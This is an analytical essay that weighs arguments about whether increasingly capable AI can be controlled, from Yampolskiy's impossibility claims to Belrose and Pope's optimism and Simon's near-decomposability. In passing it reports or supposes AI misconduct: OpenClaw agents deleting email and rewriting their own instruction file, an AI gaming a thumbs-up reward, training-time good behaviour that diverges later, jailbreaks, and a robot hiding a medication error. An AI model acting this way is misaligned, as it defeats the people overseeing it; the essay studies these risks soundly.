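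Researchers working on directed systems would usually call this a failure, because the agents stopped pursuing what the search rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues think it is also the source of nearly everything of moral worth. Love, justice and intellectual life would disappear if people only tried to have as many descendants as possible. So the designer of an open-ended search may want the agents to outgrow their explicit incentives, while most AI safety research aims to prevent that.

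This is a real tension, but the people judging evolution's outcome are themselves products of it. They approve of where their values went because they hold those values. An AI that had outgrown its incentives might be just as pleased with the outcome, but that would not reassure anyone who had wanted something else from it. Evolution also shows only how far a search can drift when no one tries to steer it, and a supervised search might not drift as far.

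Human interventions have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and researchers produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological damage and failed to solve the intended problem. People who release toads give up the control that fox breeders have over which animals reproduce in each generation.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose ways to measure how much control is possible. One is to run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random numbers, and see how far the copies diverge. If they end up in similar places, the search is more predictable than it looks. Another is to train a controller to learn which incentives would produce a result that the experimenter has specified exactly. This would separate the problem of steering a search from the problem of stating what you want, though it wouldn't help anyone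 who can't state it. In a third test, a search must find many new behaviours for a robot without ever trying one that crashes it into a wall, because a search that has to try a disaster to learn to avoid it isn't safe outside a simulation.

### Does novelty make harm unpredictable?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, try to derive one of the difficulties from the definition of open-endedness. They use a definition from Hughes and colleagues, in which an observer watches a series of outputs and tries to predict later ones. Write *L*(*t*, *u*) for the expected error when the observer has seen everything up to time *t* and predicts the output at a later time *u*. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

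- **Novelty.** For any *t* and any later *u*, there is a still later time *v* at which the error is larger: *L*(*t*, *v*) > *L*(*t*, *u*).
- **Learnability.** Seeing more helps: if *t* < *u* < *v*, then *L*(*u*, *v*) < *L*(*t*, *v*).

The first condition means that some future outputs will be harder to predict than nearer ones, whatever an observer knows now. Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable, which limits how well people can foresee harm.

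The conditions are weaker than they look, because even a drifting boat counts as open-ended under this definition. Suppose that every minute the wind pushes a boat one metre upstream or downstream with equal probability. The best guess about its future position is its current one, and the expected squared error equals the number of minutes ahead. The error grows from 10 at ten minutes ahead to 100 at a hundred minutes, so the boat meets the novelty condition. Waiting 50 minutes before predicting its position at minute 100 cuts the error from 100 to 50, so it also meets the learnability condition.

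Now suppose the wind also pushes the boat one metre towards either bank every minute, and someone aboard rows it back after each gust. The boat never gets more than a metre from the middle of the river, so the rower reliably keeps it off the rocks near the banks. Its position along the river is as unpredictable as before, so the system as a whole still meets both conditions. Novelty threatens control only if the thing people care about is among the things that drift.

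Alignment means agreement between a system's behaviour and human values. Sheth and colleagues define a failure of alignment as a case where an observer judges one output acceptable but later outputs exceed the acceptable limit. They are careful to say that such a failure can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone. Their definition does give a good reason to keep checking a system after release rather than rely on a single test beforehand, because approval based on today's outputs may not hold for next year's.

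They also cite agents that are only partly open-ended. In one reported incident, an agent built with the software OpenClaw was instructed to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, it condensed the contents and lost the instruction. It then began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The first incident could have happened with any program that stored a safety rule where it might be overwritten, and it may have a simple remedy. The second is closer to the problem they have in mind, because the system was changing the means people used to guide it.

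Sheth and colleagues go further and describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They cite OpenClaw, which grew to more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. The example shows that safety lagged behind growth, but not that it had to. If developers can fix a vulnerability without reducing speed or novelty, then safety was lower than the triangle required. The trade-off applies only after developers have made all such fixes.

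Some of their own proposals do involve a trade-off. For example, they suggest limiting how much each output can differ from the one before, which makes the system easier to follow but less inventive. That trade-off is plausible, and a designer can choose how strict to make the limit.

### Yampolskiy and the demand for full control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the far stronger claim that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, an AI more intelligent than any person. He accepts that people can fully control a tic-tac-toe program, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that can also keep improving itself. He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

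| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because exercise would do the passenger good |

He argues that each type lacks either safety or control. Explicit control can be dangerous because the car takes orders literally. He also argues that the order "Disobey!" creates a paradox, because the AI violates it whether it obeys or disobeys. Under delegated control, the AI decides everything, so people control nothing. He describes the two types in between as mixtures that trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

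The paradox proves little about control as Chin and colleagues define it, because nobody can attain a goal that contradicts itself. An army isn't out of control just because a soldier can't carry out the order "disobey this order". One critic of *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, in which Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen summarize the paper, complained that the arguments depend on unusual meanings of words and don't address the substance.

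Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is more substantial. One proposal he considers would have a superintelligence do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He replies that those wiser people would have different values from ours, so the AI would be serving someone else. He adds that an AI with the same values as ours would be useless as an adviser. But an adviser can know more than we do without having different values. A doctor who shares a patient's goal of curing the illness is still useful because she knows more medicine. Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that a person whom the AI overrules for their own good isn't in control, however good the result.

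The critic's most damaging point is about the cases in the middle of the table, where the car pulls over safely or works out why the passenger asked it to stop. Most people would want such a car, but Yampolskiy gives these cases a single sentence in that part of his argument. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that they can't work.

Yampolskiy also proposes a general version of the trade-off, comparing capability and control to a particle's position and momentum in physics, where the more exactly one is fixed, the less exactly the other can be. He concludes that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform". The physical principle sets an exact lower limit on the product of the two uncertainties, but he gives no measure of capability or control that would allow a comparable calculation. The second half of his claim is also too broad. Restrictions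 reduce useful work only when they rule out something that would have served the purpose. A chess program restricted to legal moves, for example, still beats every human player.

Yampolskiy says that a system general enough to be an AGI can fail in infinitely many ways, so infinitely many problems will remain no matter how many patches developers add. But one patch can cover infinitely many cases, as when the lottery organisers discarded every number outside the range from 1 to 49.

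Much of the paper surveys impossibility results from other fields, such as Rice's theorem on testing arbitrary programs and Ashby's law of requisite variety. Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the summary by Yampolskiy and colleagues, thought it dwelt on some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold this survey. A natural objection to some of these results is that developers design the AI themselves, so they can choose one they are able to check instead of facing an arbitrary program. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but thinks it unlikely in practice. About 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading machine-learning conference might attend a workshop on safety. If each of them were ten times as productive as the others, safety researchers would have roughly a 9% chance of building the first AGI, and there would be a 91% chance that it was what he calls an arbitrary one.

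The arithmetic is right, but it estimates who will reach general AI first and doesn't show that control is impossible. Even people with no interest in safety would train their system to do things they wanted, so it wouldn't be arbitrary. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes the related point that another impossibility argument, based on the theory of computation, doesn't rule out practical work on safety.

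Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on the standard he sets. He writes that with risks to humanity's existence there is no such thing as partial safety. By that standard, almost any gap in control is decisive, and there will always be gaps. In Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, which announces his later book, he argues that people should not develop AI without proof that they can control it. But he also grants that people could give up some capability for some control and get a very beneficial system that presents only a limited risk. So his case supports the view that some goals stay out of reach, but it would predict catastrophe only if someone also showed that a small gap in control can't stay small.

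### Machines that maintain themselves

Landry and Ellen try to show this with substrate-needs convergence, the theory in *Lenses of Control* that machines will come to reshape the world to suit their own substrate, the physical material they are made of. People are made of carbon compounds, and computers mostly of silicon and metal. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the idea, limits it to AI comprehensive enough to form a fully self-sufficient ecosystem of machines. This class is narrower than AGI, since it excludes an AI that can do any office job but still relies on people to build its chips and repair its power supply.

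*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps and claims only that it is plausible. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Any system, however intelligent, can sense, model and act on its surroundings only to a limited extent.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even it can't foresee.
3. Some of those effects will make parts of the machinery act in more growth-oriented ways than intended.
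4. Selection favours the parts that grow over the parts that stick to the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have.
6. Goals that don't serve the parts' own needs therefore give way, little by little, to goals that do.
7. Silicon machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
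9. The machinery therefore keeps expanding until it has destroyed all biological life.

The first two steps are easy to accept, because no system can sense everything or foresee all the consequences of what it does. The third is plausible if the machinery is large and changes often, because some changes will happen to help a part persist or spread. The fourth is ordinary natural selection, if parts pass on whatever makes them grow.

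The seventh step is weaker than it first appears because it depends on the earlier ones. Silicon melts above 1,400°C, a temperature that would kill a person, but chip factories already contain deadly heat inside furnaces while people work nearby. Conditions across the planet become incompatible with human life only if the machines expand without limit. One critic added that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that a population doesn't make decisions as a group, so even if some machines left, others would stay, and those would be the ones that mattered to people on Earth.

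That leaves the fifth step, which supporters and critics both call the crux. If it is false, a sufficiently capable AI can find and remove the parts that start to grow out of line, and the sixth and ninth steps don't follow.

### Does the control needed outgrow the control available?

Ellen defends the fifth step by comparing two kinds of feedback, control and selection. A controller has to detect an effect, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with its goals and then correct it. It loses some information at every stage, and it can only correct the effects it tracks. Selection works without these steps, on any physical effect that happens to help a part survive or spread, whether or not anything has detected it. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a shorter statement of the theory, says that control methods can't constrain most of the effects an AGI's parts have on their environment.

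Every controller leaves some effects uncontrolled. A thermostat, for example, does not control most of what happens in an office. A controller can still achieve its goals if it catches the effects that would undermine them, and it may not need to catch all of those.

A small model shows what share of runaway parts a controller must remove to keep their number limited. Suppose that each week the existing runaway parts multiply by 1.5, the controller removes a fixed share of them, and then one new runaway part appears. If the controller removes half, the number settles at about four. If it removes only a fifth, there are more than 45,000 after 50 weeks. The number stays limited as long as the controller removes more than a third each week, so imperfect control doesn't have to deteriorate.

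Supporters of the theory can reasonably reply that the share in this model won't stay fixed, because selection favours the parts that are hardest to find. If one runaway part in a thousand escapes detection altogether, its descendants will multiply by 1.5 every week while the controller deals with the rest. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares this to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist it and kill the host. The fifth step therefore also requires that parts that escape detection keep appearing, and that the controller never learns to find them in time, even when they have become numerous. Neither claim follows from the fact that control is limited.

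One critic in the discussion objected that engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups, so that small errors cancel out, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. Another said that the theory depends on an "incompetent superintelligence", one that hasn't put enough effort into monitoring itself. The post's author answered that no amount of effort would be enough because the task is impossible, which repeats the fifth step without defending it.

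Ellen's answer about backups is better. He argues that backups work in aircraft because the software stays the same and engineers know which errors to look for. An AGI would keep changing its own code and hardware, so its safeguards would be protecting a system they weren't designed for. This is a serious difficulty because constant change is likely to create blind spots that the safeguards share. Three independent checks that each miss one fault in a thousand will together miss only one in a billion, but a fault in a shared blind spot gets past all three. Still, an AI might be able to test its safeguards before making a change, or refuse changes that it couldn't check.

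A supporter in the same discussion pointed to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company had tightened its procedures after two earlier crashes. Small lapses had combined in a way nobody was looking for. The case shows that extra safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show errors accumulating until the whole system is lost, which the theory predicts.

*Lenses of Control* responds that engineering successes are of the wrong kind, because they consist of making a design do what engineers intended, such as preventing plane crashes. Engineers have put far less effort into controlling how aviation affects society, or how those effects shape the next generation of aircraft. The essay's more striking example is the plough, which increased food production but also helped bring about dense populations, powerful elites and large-scale warfare, and these in turn drove further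 inventions. The point is sound and weakens the comparison with aircraft. But it only gives a reason to expect unintended effects, whereas the fifth step requires that nothing can control those effects for as long as the system exists.

When someone asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that readers would first have to spend time understanding the shape of the argument. The theory's supporters may have a proof, but they don't give one in these exchanges. They also deny that the argument needs infinite time, as another critic suspected, but they don't say how much it does need. The difference between 50 years and 50 million matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to build.

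Another commenter accepted the whole theory and asked why an AI that cared about people wouldn't foresee the danger and shut itself down. The post's author thought this might work in a laboratory, but not once the system had spread around the world. By then, shutting down could make matters worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would be left running.

Another objection is that the same reasoning seems to show that humanity must destroy the living world even without AI, since people can't foresee all the effects of what they do and competition rewards groups that grow at others' expense. *Lenses of Control* answers that people depend on that world, so those who ruin their surroundings suffer for it and are pushed back towards balance, whereas self-sufficient machines would face no such pressure. If that answer is right, dependence can prevent some of the harm that the theory says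 control can't. As long as an AI needs people to make its chips and keep its power on, any part of it that harmed them would cut off its own supplies.

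## The case that an intricate system can still be directed

Much of the case for the trade-off rests on what people can't foresee, such as the products of an open-ended search or the side effects of machines that maintain themselves. Chess programs suggest that this unpredictability may matter less than it seems. A programmer who plays chess badly can't work out in her head what move her program will make next, because if she could, she would play as well as it does, but she can be almost certain that it will beat her.

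### Steering without forecasting

The result is predictable because the program responds to whatever happens. If the opponent makes an unexpected move, the program searches for another route to checkmate. Many different games therefore end the same way, so an observer can predict the ending without knowing which moves will lead to it.

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson raise the opposite worry in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so better measurements extend predictions very little. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence is much less useful where a system is chaotic, since nobody can base plans on predictions they can't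 make. One commenter went further and said that no agent can control what it can't predict.

Other commenters replied that people have always found ways to cope with whatever weather arrives, as well as forecasting it. An expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but tries to keep it where the flippers can control it. Similarly, a planner can avoid relying on unpredictable steps.

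Control can require very little prediction, as balancing a broom on one hand shows. Suppose the broom's tilt doubles every second unless someone corrects it, and the person holding it can judge the tilt to within 0.1 degrees. Left uncorrected, a tilt of 0.1 degrees will grow to more than 50 degrees in nine seconds. If the person can't see which way the broom leans at the start, they can't predict which way it will fall. But someone who straightens it every second can keep the tilt within about 0.2 degrees for hours. So the commenter who tied control to prediction was partly right, but someone balancing a broom, like the controller of Rule 30, has to predict only a short way ahead.

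A person balancing a broom fails if they look away for nine seconds or if someone else keeps pushing it. Both problems came up in a discussion where one commenter described chaotic systems as steerable because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Another replied that steering them takes constant intervention and gets much harder when other agents in the system correct for the push faster than the controller can repeat it. Fish, voters and traders do adjust in this way, so the case for steering them is weaker for ecosystems and economies than for weather or brooms.

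The chess example is hard to apply to general AI because any legal moves will do if the chess program wins. It matters how a general AI raises a company's profits, since some ways are fraudulent, and an observer who can predict only the result can't rule those out. The programmer's confidence also depends on knowing the chess program's goal. If someone had secretly set it to lose, it would pursue that goal just as reliably, and her prediction would be wrong.

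### Any goal with any ability

It is easy to make a chess program play to lose. A simple program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it could reach, and chooses moves that lead toward the highest score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same search will choose moves that lead toward defeat.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which says, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. If he is right, greater capability doesn't automatically bring particular goals, and an AGI could have the goal of doing what people ask. That counts against the strongest version of the trade-off, in which directing an AGI is impossible. Landry and Ellen could reply that such an AGI wouldn't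 keep its goal, because their theory is about how goals change over time.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, that people who could build a human-level AI could build it with any such goal, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build. He also points out that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. One reader objected that some goals are too complicated for an agent of a given intelligence to have, and thought Armstrong was really defending a different claim, that if an agent with some goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. That claim is enough here, because limited assistants that try to do what people ask are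 clearly possible, so much more intelligent ones would be too.

Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis also allows for a superintelligence with a disastrous goal, as in his well-known example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the practical lesson that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

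The orthogonality thesis implies only that unwanted goals are possible. How likely they are depends on how developers choose and train their systems. People sometimes draw a gloomier conclusion, which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes to the name, because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". If goals really were uncorrelated with everything developers do, an AI would be extremely unlikely to share human goals.

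One objection is that goals and abilities develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. The claim is plausible for organisms, but the thesis covers every kind of mind that could exist, not only those that evolved. The objection is stronger as a practical warning that if a network acquires its skills and goals in the same training, developers may not be able to replace the goals later and keep the skills.

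*Orthogonality is expensive* summarises a related argument by the blogger Beren. A system that repeatedly faces the same few goals can store shortcuts for them, while one that must serve any goal equally well can't rely on those shortcuts. A chess program that has learned to recognise winning positions can make little use of that knowledge if someone asks it to get both knights into the corners. It can still search for a way, but it will be slower and play worse. Beren concludes that real systems will fall between full generality and narrow specialisation. This makes changing a system's goal harder but not impossible, and developers who want one stable goal, such as being helpful, may not need to change it often.

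Müller and Cannon (2022), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The usual argument that AI threatens human existence combines this thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They think the claim about superintelligence relies on a notion of general intelligence, while the thesis relies only on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If so, the two don't fit together, perhaps because a generally intelligent system could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. The same doubt applies when the thesis is used to support the hope that a highly capable system can be directed. But a system could write a good essay on why paperclips don't matter and still keep making them, so a wider range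 of abilities doesn't by itself determine what a system will pursue.

### Two watchmakers

The orthogonality thesis treats a goal as something one could set separately from the rest of the system. Whether that is realistic depends on how the system is built. The social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems usually consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on. He used "complex" in much the same sense as people do in the debate about control.

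He explained why such layers are common with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down whatever he is assembling, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it when he is interrupted. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

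Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. If *p* is this chance and *n* is the number of parts in a unit, finishing the unit takes an average of ((1 − *p*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1)/*p* attempts to add a part.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Units to finish for each watch | 1 | 111 |
| Parts in each unit | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing a unit without interruption | about 1 in 23,000 | about 9 in 10 |
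| Average attempts to add a part, per watch | about 2.3 million | about 1,170 |

At one part a minute, Hora needs about 20 hours to finish a watch, while Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work, roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon put the figure at about 4,000 because he counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's tries at a unit. Hora does lose five parts' work on average when the phone rings, but nine times out of ten it doesn't ring and he adds all ten parts.

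The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption falls to 0.1%, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Layers are most valuable to large systems that are often disturbed, which fairly describes most living things. Simon concluded that most of the complex systems we see in nature have layers because layered systems were the ones that had time to evolve.

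### Why layers help with control

The story is about building a complex system, but Simon's idea of near-decomposability is more useful for directing one. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly, but the subsystems affect one another only weakly. Each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the overall behaviour of the others.

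His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, and a difference between two rooms halves every two days. If both differences start at 8°C, then after three hours the cubicles are practically the same temperature, but the rooms still differ by about 7.7°C. Someone who wants one room at 20°C for the afternoon can therefore ignore the rest of the building and needs only one thermometer in the room.

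Another of his examples shows how much effort this can save. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and will need about 500. The number of parts is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from being able to adjust one part and find out whether it is right without getting all the others right too.

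Weak connections can still matter over a long period. After two weeks, the rooms in the example differ by less than 0.1°C, so anyone who wants to keep one warm for a month has to consider the whole building. Some subsystems also have strong connections to nearly everything. Simon found that most industries in an economy depend mainly on a few others, but he made an exception for consumers, who buy from most industries.

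Simon's more serious doubt about his own evidence was that complex systems without layers may largely escape our observation and understanding, because following all their interactions would take more memory and computation than we have. If so, the world may look more orderly than it is, and the systems we find hardest to direct may be the ones without the structure he described. He acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, so we have to check each kind separately.

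### Whether trained networks have such structure

Researchers have found some separation between parts of neural networks, though the story of the watchmakers gives little reason to expect it. Nobody assembles a network from stable units, and training changes all its weights together. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) examined image and language models on tasks that combine simpler subtasks. They often found a subnetwork that handled one subtask, and they could remove it while the other subnetworks kept working.

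In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for this on a larger scale. They gave six language models 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. For each task they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas.

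They then interfered with the neurons that mattered for one task and measured the effect on others. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same area but by only 2.5% in other areas. The separation was clearest for language and weaker for physical reasoning, where the figures were 16.0% and 4.1%. This looks a good deal like near-decomposability, in which the connections between areas are weak but not negligible. In GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. If capability required every part to depend on every other, we would expect the more capable models to show less separation than GPT-2, but they showed more. The comparison is limited, though, because it includes only one weak model.

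Some networks may seem tangled only because researchers examine one neuron at a time. For example, two neurons might have activity levels of 5 and 3, with one task using their sum, 8, and another using their difference, 2. Both tasks depend on both neurons, but raising each neuron's activity by 1 changes the sum to 10 and leaves the difference at 2, so someone can adjust the first task without affecting the second.

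Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for combinations of this kind. In one type of small network trained on 11 tasks, they tried to disable either of two unrelated tasks while sparing the other. They scored each attempt, with 0 meaning no separation. The best score was 0.08 when they divided up individual neurons and 0.47 when they used combinations of neurons. In networks whose neurons do specialise, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. They also separated grammar from meaning in language models, testing whether sentences with similar grammar sat close together in one part of the model's internal representation and sentences with similar meaning in another. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that people can change one during use without affecting the other.

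These results weaken the claim that a capable network can't be separated into parts, but they are less helpful to developers than they might seem. The areas that Han and colleagues found correspond to subjects, while many of the traits developers want from a model, such as honesty, apply to every subject. Developers may not be able to adjust honesty separately and tell when they have it right, even if they can do so for arithmetic.

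### Access to the inside

Developers have a more direct advantage over forest managers, because they can change any part of their system. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope emphasise this by comparing training an AI with raising a child (quoted in Steven Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Parents have to work from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told out of rebellion. Developers can do what parents would need full access to a child's brain to do, which is to observe and modify everything in the network and calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour they want.

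In a related post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pope divides methods of control into three groups.

| Method | With people | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (influencing what someone sees or hears) | Offers, threats and arguments, which the other person remembers | Developers choose the whole input and can try many versions without the AI knowing |
| Training (influencing how someone learns) | Schooling and propaganda, which reach only part of a person's experience | Developers choose the data and the reward for each action, then test the result in millions of situations |
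| Run-time intervention (changing someone's thinking directly) | Crude methods, such as getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable | Researchers routinely alter a model's internal activity |

Pope adds that researchers can restore an AI to its original state after each experiment. This is a good answer to the worry that people get only one attempt at directing a complex system. By contrast, nobody can return Australia to its state before cane toads were introduced and try something else. Successful methods are also cheap to reuse. Pope notes that spending $50 million to control one person perfectly would make little economic sense, but the same sum could pay for a method that works on every copy of an AI.

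The usual reply is that developers can have access to a system without understanding it. Byrnes accepts that they can see and change every weight, but he thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana". Aircraft designers could explain much sooner why a plane pitches to the left in thin air. Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, also sees a huge gap between having the weights and knowing what they do. He expects research on closing that gap to make AI more capable before it makes AI safer.

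Pope answered that Soares had missed his point about optimisation. Developers train networks by gradient descent, a method that calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a score and then shifts all the weights to improve that score. To do the same, a park manager would need to know how a slight change in the numbers of each species would affect the park's goals, and be able to make all those changes at once. Pope is right that gradient descent is a powerful kind of control, and that it works even if the developers have no idea what any weight does.

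The most serious objection, however, is that gradient descent improves whatever the score measures. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Sam Marks imagined an AI that gets its reward when a person presses a thumbs-up button. Suppose that during training people press the button exactly when they are happy with the result. An AI that wants to please people and an AI that wants the button pressed will then behave identically and get the same scores, so gradient descent doesn't push the second toward the first. The difference appears only later, when the second AI finds a way to get the button pressed without pleasing anyone. Full access to the weights doesn't help unless someone understands them well enough to tell which AI they have.

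Pope answers that human values are easy for a network to learn and act on, so an AI would adopt them before it became capable enough to do great harm. Soares agrees that an AI will easily work out what people want, but doubts that it will care. He expects its behaviour to match their wishes in training and then differ from them in new situations. He also notes that first theories often fail outside the conditions in which people tested them, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. Physicists could correct their theory afterwards, but he thinks people may not get a second chance with a superintelligence. Restoring an earlier copy helps only while people can still do it.

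Belrose and Pope also disagree with their critics about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Pope sees them as evidence of control, since the model does what the user wants. He compares the contest between developers and users to a game of ping-pong, in which the ball reverses direction because the players hit it, not because it has an inherent tendency to do so. But as Marks replied, the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text whatever anyone typed. Users can easily make it do so, which shows that they can control the model but also that the developer has failed to reach its goal.

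Byrnes mainly objects that the essay assumes future AI will resemble today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. He expects powerful AI to keep learning, as brains do, so it would keep changing after researchers had tested it. Belrose replied that researchers could let the system learn in many settings during the tests, and could still interrupt it, make it explain itself or return it to an earlier state. Her reply is convincing for anything the system is likely to learn during the tests, but less so for a system that has been at work for five years, because returning it to its tested state would also erase anything useful it had learned since.

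Belrose and Pope think that control can keep pace with capability because each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter under Byrnes's post, agreed, provided that each generation can make sure the next one really shares its goals. He pointed out that people might achieve only a weaker form of control, using enough monitoring and other safeguards to get a great deal of useful work from an AI whose goals they can't vouch for. That wouldn't guarantee control of the next generation, but he thought it could still be very valuable.

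## The case for settling for partial control

Greenblatt's weaker form of control relies on close monitoring. Minai would also settle for less than full control of an AGI, but he expects such agents to be too numerous, and to learn too much on their own, for anyone to monitor. He wants them to behave well because of their character and upbringing, as people and dogs do, and he thinks developers should expect no more of an AGI than of a person or a dog.

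### Good enough behaviour

Bounded alignment takes its name from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people rarely have the time or knowledge to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. A traveller, for example, walks into the first decent restaurant instead of comparing every menu in town. Minai similarly asks for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, but not necessarily the best.

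The standard allows exceptions partly because people disagree. If a care-home resident asks her robot attendant for wine and her daughter has told it not to bring any, one of them will object whatever it does. Minai concludes that an AI aligned with everyone is no more realistic than a person aligned with everyone. He is right, but the robot can still be controlled when people disagree about what it should do. The home's manager could have complete control of it even if the daughter objected to its actions.

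Minai's main argument concerns direction. He lists safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and thirteen performance attributes, including autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning. Nobody can write instructions for everything that might happen in a care home, so a useful robot attendant has to work out many steps for itself. Minai thinks it would need all thirteen performance attributes, or it would keep making bad choices and asking for help. But the inventiveness it needs to calm a frightened resident would also let it hide a medication error from the nurse. And if it keeps learning for decades, it may gradually lose the good behaviour it had when it left the factory.

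The list is too long to support Minai's conclusion. It includes exceptional abilities that human attendants neither have nor need. Some performance attributes also make an agent easier to direct. Yampolskiy's self-driving car, for example, is better at following an order to stop if it understands why the passenger gave it. In Minai's argument, lifelong learning weakens control the most, because it can make earlier tests out of date, but developers can limit it. An attendant could learn only through monthly updates that the manufacturer tests first. It would then take longer to notice that a resident no longer likes porridge, but that is a small loss.

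Minai also objects to the usual practice of training a model on a huge amount of data and correcting its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would rather teach values in stages from the beginning, as owners house-train a puppy before it can get into more complicated trouble. He would also make agents more like animals, so that people could guess their motives as they guess a dog's. He doesn't test either idea, and he admits that even good character can fail under stress.

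### More copies and greater abilities

Minai points out that AGI agents, unlike people and animals, could easily copy their minds, and he expects there to be millions or billions of them. To see why this matters, imagine a city of a million people who each do something unacceptable on one day in a hundred, independently of one another. The city will have about 10,000 incidents a day and almost never more than 10,500, so it can hire enough police, nurses and repair crews.

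If a million copies of one AI with the same record replaced the people, they might all make the same mistake in the same circumstances. The city could then have no incidents for 99 days and a million on the hundredth. The average would be the same as it was with the people, but the city couldn't cope with a million incidents in one day.

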